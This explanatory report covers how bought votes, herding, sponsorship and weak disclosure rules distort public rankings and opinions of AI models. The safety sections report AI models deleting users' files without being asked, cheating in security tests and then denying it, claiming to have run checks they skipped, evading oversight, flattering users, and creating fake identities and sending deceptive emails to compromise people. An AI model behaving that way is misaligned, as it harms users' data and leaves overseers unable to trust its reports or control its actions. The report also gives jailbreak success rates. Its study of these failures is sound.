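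### Votes for sale on Product Hunt

Product Hunt ranks each day's new technology products by users' upvotes. Cao (2019), in *Information Frictions in New Venture Finance*, found that drops in rank unrelated to the products themselves reduced early-stage fundraising by 9.5%.

Product Hunt upvotes are cheap. The blog post *How Much Does It Cost to Hit #1 on Product Hunt* reports that marketers who coordinate voters in WhatsApp and Telegram groups quoted $30 for 15 upvotes and $150 for at least 60. One marketer listed eight clients they had supposedly helped reach the top three. These are sellers' claims, and no purchase was needed to collect them.

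Kerzhner, writing for the Product Hunt team in *Vote selling on Product Hunt*, acknowledges that vote sellers contact makers every day after they launch a product. To limit the effect of bought votes, the site gives each vote a different number of points. A vote from someone with a new Gmail address and no record of useful contributions earns no points. A vote carries significant weight if the voter has contributed before and has a company email address linked to a genuine LinkedIn profile.

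Sixty votes from new accounts would therefore add nothing to a product's score. Sellers can respond by buying old accounts or recruiting people who have established ones. In a reply to Kerzhner, one user asked whether the site detects accounts that start voting again after years of inactivity. Another claimed that a vote-selling group had recently lifted a product to third place in the final hour, but gave no proof.

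The weights make the ranking harder to buy but also less representative of the people who might use the product. Kerzhner accepts that some of the people whose votes earn no points may be sincere. If an AI company's launch attracts many ordinary users who have never visited Product Hunt, their votes will barely affect its rank, while regular contributors with company addresses will have much more influence.

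### How an early lead grows

Bought stars and votes matter more if honest users copy them. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how people respond to earlier choices. Its 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

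The researchers randomly divided the second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. If success depended only on the songs, each song should have become equally popular in every world.

Instead, the songs' shares of downloads varied more between worlds than between groups of people who had chosen independently. In all eight worlds, popular songs also got a larger share of downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller share, than when people chose independently. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Model leaderboards and usage rankings are also sorted lists, so they probably influence people more than the same figures would in no particular order.

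The counts in those experiments were real. In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, described in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the true popularity ranking and showed it to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not keep the reversed order.

A single vote can start herding. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied 101,281 comments on a news discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly added an upvote or a downvote to some comments and left others alone for comparison. The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Comment quality could not have caused the difference, because the extra votes were assigned at random.

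MIT News reports that herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about IT, economics, general news or "fun". Discussions of AI models are closest to IT, so the 25% figure is a poor prediction for them. Herding in IT discussions may, however, have been present but too weak to detect.

Votes can make a post more popular without changing anyone's opinion, by making it easier to find. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment in which the computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger used a program to pick the newest Reddit post every two minutes for five months. The program randomly upvoted each post, downvoted it or left it alone, sometimes after waiting up to an hour. Reddit uses votes to decide which posts appear in people's feeds, so an early vote for a post praising an AI model can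 affect readers who never look at the post's score.

### Why users corrected false downvotes

In Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, false downvotes led more people to downvote a comment but also more people to upvote it, and its final rating was about the same as if nobody had interfered. Sinan Aral, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative ratings than of positive ones, and more likely to correct them.

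The researchers also found that false votes of either sort made people more likely to vote, and most votes on the site were positive. The extra votes can cancel out an attack. Suppose that 10 of every 100 readers normally vote on a comment, 8 up and 2 down, for a net score of 6, and that 16 vote after any false vote.

| False vote | Readers' upvotes | Readers' downvotes | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
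| None | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Up | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Down | 11 | 5 | 6 |

The false downvote lowers the share of upvotes from 80% to 69%, but the extra votes bring the net score back to 6. After a false upvote, higher turnout and more positive opinions both raise the score.

The false votes could also have attracted a different sort of voter. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), written by one of the researchers, reports little evidence of this. Groups of users who had been voting all along changed how often they upvoted, so at least part of the effect was a real change of opinion.

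The same protection may not exist everywhere. Duncan Watts, who worked on the music experiments, told MIT News that the site's general positivity might explain the difference between upvotes and downvotes. In a forum where people mostly complain, higher turnout could make an attack on an AI model more damaging. Arena's voters can't correct false votes this way, because they don't see how others have voted.

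### How quality limits herding

Quality still affected how well songs did in the music experiments. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, although almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by how popular a song was among people who could not see others' choices. High download counts can persuade people to try a song, but those who dislike it can still decide not to download it, so a bad song keeps losing potential fans however many people its popularity attracts.

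The same process may explain why fake stars helped GitHub projects so briefly. Developers who install a program soon find out whether it does what they need. Upvoting a comment takes a second and has no later consequences, so people have less reason to check whether it deserves its rating. AI models are more like programs than comments, at least for tasks such as coding.

Quality protects much less when the competing models are about equally good. In the music experiments, the shares of the best songs varied most between worlds, so several good songs could have become the biggest hit. The models at the top of Arena are close enough that early publicity could decide which one most people adopt. Users would have little reason to switch, because the model they had chosen would work well.

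Blind voting prevents herding within each Arena comparison, but people can still follow the published ranking when they choose a model to use. A model that reaches first place through a lucky early score can attract more users, posts and stars, and it may keep some of them after later votes correct the score.

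## Judgments of safety under paid promotion

Herding fades when people discover for themselves that a popular product is poor. Users of an AI model soon notice if it is slow or writes badly, but most will never find out whether it is safe. A paid claim about a model's safety can therefore influence opinion for much longer than one about its speed.

### What users can find out for themselves

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which buyers can check before they buy (the colour of a dress), from experience qualities, which they learn by using the product (the taste of tinned tuna). Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). In their example, a patient whose appendix is removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased, and so can't tell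 from the experience whether the operation was necessary.

AI safety includes all three.

| When a user can judge it | General examples | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Price | Whether the maker has published safety tests |
| During use | Speed, writing style | Refusing harmless requests, deleting files |
| Never, for most users | Accuracy on unfamiliar subjects | Helping someone else build a weapon, claiming to have run checks that it skipped |

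Some failures are obvious to the person they happen to. In July 2026 several developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the model finished a task for the developer Joey Kudish and then began a cleanup he had not requested, deleting files from his home directory. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said this happened most often when users had given the model full access to their computers without the usual protections. Other developers could learn from these complaints and restrict the model's access.

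Even visible failures are hard to compare if they are rare. Suppose one model deletes files in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and another in 2. A developer who runs 200 sessions has a 2% chance of losing files with the first model and a 4% chance with the second. Telling the two models apart reliably would take about 235,000 sessions with each, whereas a large difference in speed is clear within an afternoon. The number of public complaints depends on:

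complaints = sessions × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

If nobody can notice a failure, the third term is zero, and a larger crowd does not help.

Hidden failures seem common in tests of agents. ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, tested 12 models on 100 simulated everyday tasks. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among the 26,151 runs that produced a correct result. Someone who checked only the finished work would have approved all of these runs, although about one in ten was unsafe.

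Asking a model what it did is an unreliable check. In cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), models often did not admit the cheating when questioned afterwards.

Users notice when a model refuses a harmless request, but not when it helps a stranger do harm, so their votes tend to favour models that refuse less. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

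The security company Gray Swan measures how easily attackers can get past a model's safeguards. On its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon was third in Arena's text ranking that November, when OpenAI had no model in the top ten.

### When users prefer the less safe model

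Users can also reward a model for behaving badly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

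One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, the update scored well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the good results, which it later called the wrong decision.

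Nobody had paid those users to approve. Removing every paid vote from a ranking would therefore make it a better measure of what people like, but still not a measure of safety. The public noticed the problem within days because people shared absurd examples of praise. Subtler flattery might have gone unnoticed for longer, since someone told that a bad plan is brilliant may have no reason to doubt it.

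Arena now assesses factual accuracy separately from preference. It labelled more than 2 million claims from models' answers and combined the results with ordinary votes in a new ranking, where accuracy has a default weight of 25%. This helps with false statements, but a factually accurate answer can still encourage someone to do something dangerous.

### Paid warnings about Chinese AI

Users cannot easily check claims about safety, so they have to rely more on other people's opinions. In May 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI, a US political group, was paying influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat.

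Build American AI's funding is only partly public, because it is a nonprofit and does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* describes it as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fundraising committee that said it had raised $100 million. Leading the Future's early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months, mainly to argue for federal rather than state regulation of AI.

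IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises WIRED's findings on a paid influencer campaign. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. In the second, marketing agencies offered some creators thousands of dollars per video to say that China's progress could threaten Americans' jobs, data and national security. Suggested scripts had them raise these subjects while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

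Some of the posts carried an advertising label but did not make clear that a group with backers in the American AI industry was paying for them. A viewer who knew that might have given the warning less weight, because American AI companies gain customers if people distrust their Chinese rivals.

Before the wider effort began, the leaders of Leading the Future defended it to Axios, saying they would highlight AI's benefits for workers and communities and challenge misinformation from "ideological groups". Supporters of the campaign's message also argue that competition with China is real and that the United States must invest heavily to stay ahead.

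A paid warning that "Chinese AI is a threat" may be true, even if its sponsor is hidden. But it combines several claims that need different evidence. The risk to data, for example, depends largely on who runs the model. An American company can run a downloadable Chinese model on its own servers without sending its customers' questions to China, while a user of an app run from China has no such protection.

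Arena's first safety ranking of agents provides some evidence on the separate question of whether Chinese models are more willing to help criminals. The ranking, reported in 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), covered 15 models with downloadable weights. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times per model in an isolated environment. Other AI models judged whether the tested model had helped with the request in each run.

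On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was second lowest at 8.4%, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash, also Chinese, was highest at 44.2%. Country of origin was therefore a poor guide to a particular model's behavior. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing, which a user who read only the final answer would miss.

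Arena did not include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so this ranking cannot show how Chinese models compare with them. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open models did worst in Gray Swan's tests. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so a gap in a simple comparison by country could be due to openness rather than nationality. None of these tests checks for espionage or political influence, so they neither confirm nor refute the warnings about national security.

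The way the campaign spread its message is a problem even if the warnings are correct. Someone who hears the same concern from 20 unrelated creators may think 20 people reached it independently, when one client paid for all the videos. The number of posts is then better evidence of the client's budget than of how many people are worried or how good their reasons are.

### Arena's Alignment Index

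A public measure could avoid some of these problems by recording what models do instead of what people say about them. Arena introduced such a measure, the Alignment Index, on 8 October 2026. It compares 27 models using 90,000 sessions in which visitors gave an agent real work. According to Arena's changelog, the failures it counts include unauthorised actions, false attribution (crediting something to the wrong source) and deceptive completion (claiming to have finished unfinished work).

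GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations of models did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. The index can reveal problems that votes cannot, because users often miss such false claims.

The result depends heavily on how Arena labels the sessions. Software probably labels most of them, since reading 90,000 long records by hand would be very expensive. Four days after launching the index, Arena began using an AI judge for a related measure of how reliably agents use the command line.

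*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, shows how such labelling can work. It examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of them, and of evading oversight in about another 2%. An AI judge applied written rules to each session, recorded whether the behaviour was present and marked close decisions as a "tough call".

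AI judges can be biased too. Arena found in September 2026 that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the first Alignment Index, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth. If an OpenAI model had done the labelling, that ranking would deserve less trust. However, choosing the better of two answers differs from spotting a deleted file, so the bias may be smaller in labelling. Arena could check by having people and AI judges from several developers label the same sessions.

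Paid or partisan users would have trouble raising a model's score. Arena draws its agent rankings from the wider Agent Arena, where it assigns a model to each session at random, so fans cannot simply choose their favourite. Some of its other agent rankings count users' praise and approval, which a partisan could fake, but praise should matter much less to an index based on what the agent did.

Making a rival's model look less safe would be easier than making one's own look safer. Suppose each model has an equal share of the 90,000 sessions, about 3,333, and one model fails in 2% of its sessions, or about 67. An attacker who provoked failures in 70 more sessions would double the rate to about 4%. Halving it to 1% would take more than 3,300 extra sessions without a failure. If all 27 models appear equally often, the attacker would have to start about 1,900 sessions to double the rate and 90,000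 to halve it.

The attacker would also have to recognise the model and find tasks on which it reliably fails. Those failures would be real, and the model's maker would want to know about them, but they would make the model look worse than it is in ordinary use. Arena could reduce the problem by limiting how many sessions from one account count towards the index.

Arena's investors are another possible source of influence. According to IT之家, Andreessen Horowitz, which also backed Leading the Future, invested in Arena's October funding round. Arena wrote in its announcement of the round that the world needs a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe in practice. The overlap in backers does not show that anyone influenced the index, but it is a good reason to let outsiders check the labels.

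### Expert judges and free access

Experts can look for dangers that would never appear in ordinary use. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested models in 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and growing pressure, because a model's stated behaviour may differ from its actual behaviour. In cybersecurity tests, the AI Security Institute found 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models' actions included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails.

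Experts can have ties to the companies they judge. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Readers of the tracker should know about this tie, though it is not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's good score is wrong. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

Researchers also often depend on model makers for access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic has a similar programme for research on AI safety. The companies choose the recipients, who must still follow usage rules that can restrict attempts to break a model's safeguards. Companies that rank models also fund research. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) advertised grants of up to $50,000 per project for independent work on AI evaluation.

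These credits pay for little testing. Running Arena's 735 dangerous requests five times each takes 3,675 runs per model. If each run cost 50 cents, testing one model would cost about $1,840. A researcher who wanted to test the next version would have to apply again, perhaps after publishing unfavorable results about the previous one.

The best evidence on how sponsorship affects research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funding source. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on effectiveness, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable effectiveness results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence was too limited to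 determine whether sponsorship affected findings on harmful side effects.

Sponsored studies did no worse than others on the usual checks of research quality, and did better on blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who receives which treatment). Sponsorship may instead bias results through choices those checks miss, such as testing a drug against a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing result unpublished. Some of the difference in results may not be due to bias, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed.

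The figure of 1.27 is not an estimate for AI research. Drug companies often design the trials they pay for, while researchers who receive $1,000 in credits usually design their own studies. A closer parallel is AI companies that commission evaluations of their own models, since they can decide what to test and publish.

There is much less evidence on AI researchers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that more than half of the computer science faculty with traceable funding at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. This finding does not show whether the money changed their conclusions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that company access programmes reach too few kinds of researchers, provide too little money and lack independence. It also warns that the fear of losing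 an account or being sued discourages safety research, and proposes that companies promise not to punish researchers who test models in good faith.

The main argument for free access is that models would get less scrutiny without it. Universities and small nonprofits cannot always afford to test expensive models, so makers and their rivals, who have stronger interests in the results, would do much of the remaining work. This seems right, so refusing all credits would be a bad remedy. The risk comes mostly from the maker's power to choose who gets credits and whether to renew them. If makers paid into a common fund and an independent body chose the projects, researchers could publish a damaging result without risking their next grant.

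## What disclosure rules cover and whether they work

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, AI companies can legally pay people to talk about their models, in cash, credits or weekends at a resort. The law mostly requires only that the audience can tell the speaker was paid. It bans the payment itself in a few cases, mainly when the money buys a fake review or guaranteed praise. Regulators wrote these rules with shops, hotels and restaurants in mind, so the rules fit some community signals much better than others.

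### American rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as any promotional message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the seller. It need not contain words of praise. If a game developer pays a student to play its new game on a live stream, the student endorses the game just by appearing to enjoy it.

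A material connection is a tie between the endorser and the seller that could affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. Besides money, it can be a free or discounted product, early access or a chance to win a prize, even if the seller asked for nothing in return. The endorser must disclose the connection if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. The disclosure must be hard to miss, so a note on the endorser's profile page or behind a link labelled "more" is not enough.

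Disclosure does not help if the seller pays specifically for praise. In one of the FTC's examples, a manufacturer offers customers $20 each for positive reviews. Those reviews are deceptive even if every one mentions the $20. If customers may write whatever they like, a clear disclosure is normally sufficient, but they must also know that they won't be penalised for criticism. In an ambassador programme, someone who believes that a harsh post would end her free access is not really free to criticise, and labelling her posts would not solve the problem.

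Labeling a promotion as an advertisement does not excuse a false claim. An endorser may not convey anything that would be deceptive if the seller said it directly. A creator who films five attempts at a task and shows only the successful one could mislead viewers who take the clip as typical, even if the video is clearly labeled.

The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of a general ban on deceptive practices. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) added specific bans, which came fully into force on 21 October 2024. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). The rule bans fake reviews and rewards given on the condition, stated or implied, that a review express a particular sentiment. Managers must disclose who they are when they review their own company's products. But the rule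 contains no general duty to disclose gifts, so a creator who hides free credits that came without conditions does not break it, though they may be violating the general ban on deception.

The rule also bans fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, views or likes from bots or hijacked accounts. Buyers break it if they knew or should have known that the numbers were fake and used them to exaggerate their own importance for a commercial purpose. Startups that buy GitHub stars to impress investors come close to this, and the Guides list investors among the people whom such numbers can deceive. However, a star on a software site may not count as a measure of "social media influence". Stars that developers trade with each other are also harder to classify as fake than stars from bots, because they come from real people.

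### British and European rules

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and reviews that hide a reward. The ban took effect on 6 April 2025, and businesses had three months to adjust, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA puts fake reviews and endorsements in UK under spotlight* (2025). The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains the law in *Fake reviews* (2025).

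The British ban covers more than the American rule. Under the ban, a review can be a comment, an opinion in a video or a thumbs-up, and the reviewer doesn't have to be a consumer. The ban also covers "consumer review information", which includes average ratings, review counts and rankings derived from reviews. A site that publishes this information must take reasonable steps to keep it from misleading people, and may not accept commissions for a more prominent place in a ranking.

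The British approach is more lenient about prize draws. The CMA considers entering reviewers in a prize draw unlikely to count as commissioning their reviews, because no reviewer is sure to benefit. The FTC treats the chance of a prize as a possible material connection and counts a contest entry as compensation for a review.

The CMA also warns against showing reviews of one product as if they were about a materially different one. Llama 4 Maverick raised a similar problem, because the version Arena's visitors judged was not the one people could download. Old reviews can mislead in the same way, because an AI app may keep its name and reviews for years while its maker replaces the underlying model several times.

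The European Union's main law on disclosure and endorsements is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, with amendments that have applied since May 2022. Companies may not submit or commission false reviews or endorsements, including likes on social media. Businesses that display reviews must tell readers whether and how they check that reviewers used the product. Search services must disclose when a seller has paid for a higher ranking.

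### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC was slow to use its new rule. By late December 2025, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) had counted only one case alleging a violation, against Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities and credit repair programmes. The FTC also sent warning letters to ten companies that month.

In a larger case in April 2026, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of posting several thousand five-star reviews written by its employees. TruHeight had also offered customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews. The proposed order imposed a $4 million judgment but suspended part of it because the company could not pay. MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment* (2026) reports that TruHeight had to pay $750,000. If there were 3,000 fake reviews, that comes to $250 each, less than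 half a percent of the maximum penalty per violation. The payment also settled the charges over TruHeight's claims about children's height.

In May the government sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home repair business that employed no technicians. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) reports allegations that the owner, staff and relatives wrote five-star reviews and that the business bought fake ones. In November the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle allegations about its reviews, delivery times and cotton. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Shein may no longer suppress negative reviews and did not admit liability. The settlement doesn't show how much of the money was for the reviews.

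The FTC has also retreated in one case involving AI. In 2024 it banned Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant, from offering any tool that generates reviews. In late 2025 it cancelled that order on its own initiative. Mondaq reports that the FTC concluded that its complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A business that posts fake AI-written reviews still breaks the rule, but the company that sells the writing tool now faces less risk of FTC action.

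In July 2025 the CMA checked the websites of more than 100 businesses and found that over half might be breaking the law, according to BCLP's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews* (2026). It first wrote to 54 of the businesses, and Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that 90% made changes. This is the most encouraging result in the enforcement record, although the businesses that made changes may still not comply fully.

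In March 2026 the CMA opened its first formal fake-review cases under the new law, against five companies. It can fine each of them up to 10% of global turnover, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* (2026). Gordons' *Five Companies Under CMA Investigation* (2026) reports that the CMA is investigating whether the food company Pasta Evangelists offered discounts for five-star reviews, much as an AI company might offer credits for praise. It is also investigating whether the rating system of the delivery service Just Eat inflated some restaurants' scores. If the CMA can challenge how a platform calculates a score, as well as who wrote the reviews, it may be able to examine AI leaderboards too. When RPC's *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices* (2026) described the cases, the CMA was still gathering evidence and an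 update was due in September.

None of these American or British cases concerned ratings of an AI model.

### Five cases from the AI market

The table applies the rules to five ways incentives affect community signals. Its entries are interpretations of the official texts, because no court has decided such a case.

| Case | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A creator praises a model after receiving free credits | Covered, with an exception for general giveaways | Covered if the credits were in exchange for a review |
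| A user recommends a model with a paid referral link | Covered | Covered |
| A leaderboard pays people to vote | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| A discounted model tops a usage chart | Not covered | Not covered |
| An advocacy group does not name its funders | Mostly not covered | Unclear |

The creator's situation resembles an example in the FTC's Guides, in which a manufacturer hoping for publicity gives a woodworker an expensive lathe. The woodworker should disclose the gift, even though nobody required a video. Disclosing only part of a payment still misleads readers, as when someone mentions a free 99-cent app but not the $50 that came with it.

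The exception comes from an example in which a dog food manufacturer gives every buyer of its usual brand a coupon for a free bag of a new one and does not ask for reviews. If a customer then praises the new food online, her post is not an endorsement, because nobody could attribute it to the manufacturer. The same reasoning would apply to a developer who praises a model after receiving the credits that every new account gets. The limit is sensible because otherwise millions of ordinary users would need to label their opinions. But it also means that a very large giveaway could improve public opinion of a model without any recipient having to disclose the gift.

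The FTC says a blogger who reviews coffee makers and earns a share of each sale through a link should disclose this clearly. The same applies to a coding tutorial with an affiliate link to an AI model. A referral link sent privately to a friend is harder to classify and almost impossible to police.

The American rules are poorly suited to paid voting. Yupp paid users whichever model they chose, so the payments did not depend on a particular sentiment, and the users had no tie to the models' makers. A maker that paid people to vote for its own model would come much closer to violating the ban on buying positive reviews. But the ban covers evaluations published on a site that receives and displays them, and a blind vote usually appears only as a tiny part of a score. The voter also does not know which product she is evaluating, unless she has learned to recognise it. A court might still find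 the scheme deceptive under the general law.

British law is broader because it covers rankings as well as reviews. If blind votes count as reviews, a leaderboard must take reasonable steps to keep bought votes from distorting its scores. But the law protects consumers, and many people who use AI leaderboards are choosing models for a business.

Payments to the company that runs a ranking are easier to judge. In another of the FTC's examples, a website ranks wireless headphones and accepts money for higher places. This is deceptive even if the site discloses that manufacturers pay it. If the payments don't affect the ranking, the site should still disclose them clearly. By the same reasoning, a leaderboard that sells evaluations to model makers should disclose this where people read the ranking, not only in a press release.

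None of these rules cover a discount that moves a model up a usage chart, because nobody has endorsed or reviewed anything and the tokens reflect real use. The chart alone is not misleading, but an advertisement that called the model the developers' favourite without mentioning that it had been half price might be. A maker that inflated its count by buying its own tokens through false accounts would have a much weaker defence, though token counts do not clearly qualify as an indicator of social media influence.

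The advocacy group, Build American AI, is the most complicated case. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) reports that no federal rule requires people to disclose payment for political support on social media, and that the FTC exempts political messages from its own requirement. Only four states have rules, which apply to state and local races. The group's posts about Chinese AI were about policy, but they could also affect which models people use. Praise for American AI could in principle count as an endorsement, because the FTC's definition of a "product" includes a whole industry. Warnings against Chinese AI could not count as endorsements, but deceptive ones might break the general law against deception.

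The FTC also has little power over genuine nonprofits, although it can act against groups that mainly serve the interests of companies. Even a commercial disclosure doesn't have to give every detail of a connection. It must give people enough information to judge how much the connection matters, which a bare "ad" label may not do. But the rules do not clearly require a sponsor to name its own donors.

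### How many paid posts carry a label

*How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025), the largest study of compliance with disclosure rules, estimated that 96% of the sponsored Twitter posts in its sample were undisclosed. The sample contained more than 100 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands with large followings. Only 773,393 of them carried a disclosure such as #ad, and the study estimated that another 19 million were advertisements without a label.

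Nobody has a list of hidden advertisements, so the researchers had to infer them from the wording. They trained a program to distinguish disclosed advertisements from posts that seemed ordinary because they contained common casual phrases, such as "laugh out loud", and none of the most common advertising phrases. They removed these phrases before training so that the program had to learn from the rest of the text. On posts it had not seen, the program recognised 91.8% of the ordinary posts and 89.2% of the advertisements.

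The program then classified 76% of the remaining posts as ordinary. Some of those were advertisements it had missed, and some of the posts it flagged were innocent. The researchers corrected for both errors:

true ordinary share = (share classified as ordinary − share of ads missed) ÷ (share of ordinary posts recognised − share of ads missed)

The test results give (0.760 − 0.108) ÷ (0.918 − 0.108), or about 80%, so roughly one in five of the remaining posts was a hidden advertisement.

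The program detects commercial language, not payment, so it can mistake an unpaid fan who announces a new product in the brand's own words for a sponsored influencer. The casual posts used for training may also have been unusually easy to recognise. But the headline figure is robust to quite large errors, because so few posts had labels. If the program wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary posts instead of 8%, the estimated number of hidden advertisements would fall from 19 million to about 5.6 million, but 88% of sponsored posts would still be undisclosed.

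Ershov and colleagues also trained a more cautious version, using random unlabelled posts as its examples of ordinary posts. It put the undisclosed share at 81.7% rather than 96%, which implies only about 3.5 million hidden advertisements. The study is therefore strong evidence that most sponsored posts had no label, but much weaker evidence of how many there were.

Researchers can identify links that pay a commission without guessing from the wording. A 2018 study of such links found that 93% on YouTube and 95% on Pinterest had no disclosure. The European Commission and national authorities examined 576 influencers and found that only a fifth systematically disclosed their advertising.

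Stricter rules brought only a small improvement on Twitter. The average brand left 98.4% of its sponsored posts undisclosed in 2014 and 94.4% in 2021, although the FTC had issued clearer instructions and sent warnings in between. In December 2019, the FTC told influencers to put the disclosure at the beginning of a post, but only nine of the 268 brands clearly changed where the disclosure appeared. Those nine, which included Disney and Best Buy, also began to disclose many more of their posts, so a minority of companies seem to take the rules seriously.

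Daniel Ershov and Matthew Mitchell studied Instagram influencers in Germany, where disclosure rules are stringent, and found that 40% to 60% of sponsored posts were undisclosed. In a study of only 100 American Instagram influencers, the figure was 88%. Germany's stricter regulation may explain the difference, but the studies used different samples and methods.

Weak penalties probably explain much of the non-compliance. When Ershov and colleagues wrote their paper, the FTC had never fined an influencer and had fined only one brand, the tea company Teami, for poor disclosure. Teami paid $1 million, while a single celebrity post could cost around $250,000. Most complaints also concern famous people, so a little-known creator who praises a coding tool has little reason to expect trouble.

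A platform's rules can discourage disclosure. California requires labels on paid political posts, but TikTok removes paid political content. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an influencer and a candidate's campaign agreed to disclose a payment in the comments so TikTok would not delete the video. In seven such cases, the disclosure ended up in a section for potentially offensive comments, where few viewers would look.

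The Twitter data end before ChatGPT's release, so they provide no direct evidence about AI companies. Brands founded after 2000 and brands with more followers disclosed slightly less than others, which suggests that disclosure may also be lower in the AI industry, which is young and has a large online audience.

### How audiences respond

Labels would matter little if people could recognise advertisements without them. Ershov and colleagues showed Twitter users sponsored posts with the labels removed, and 34% of the users failed to identify the posts as sponsored. The researchers see this as evidence that hidden advertising can mislead a sizeable minority. Most users did recognise the posts as sponsored, although some of them may suspect any post that mentions a brand.

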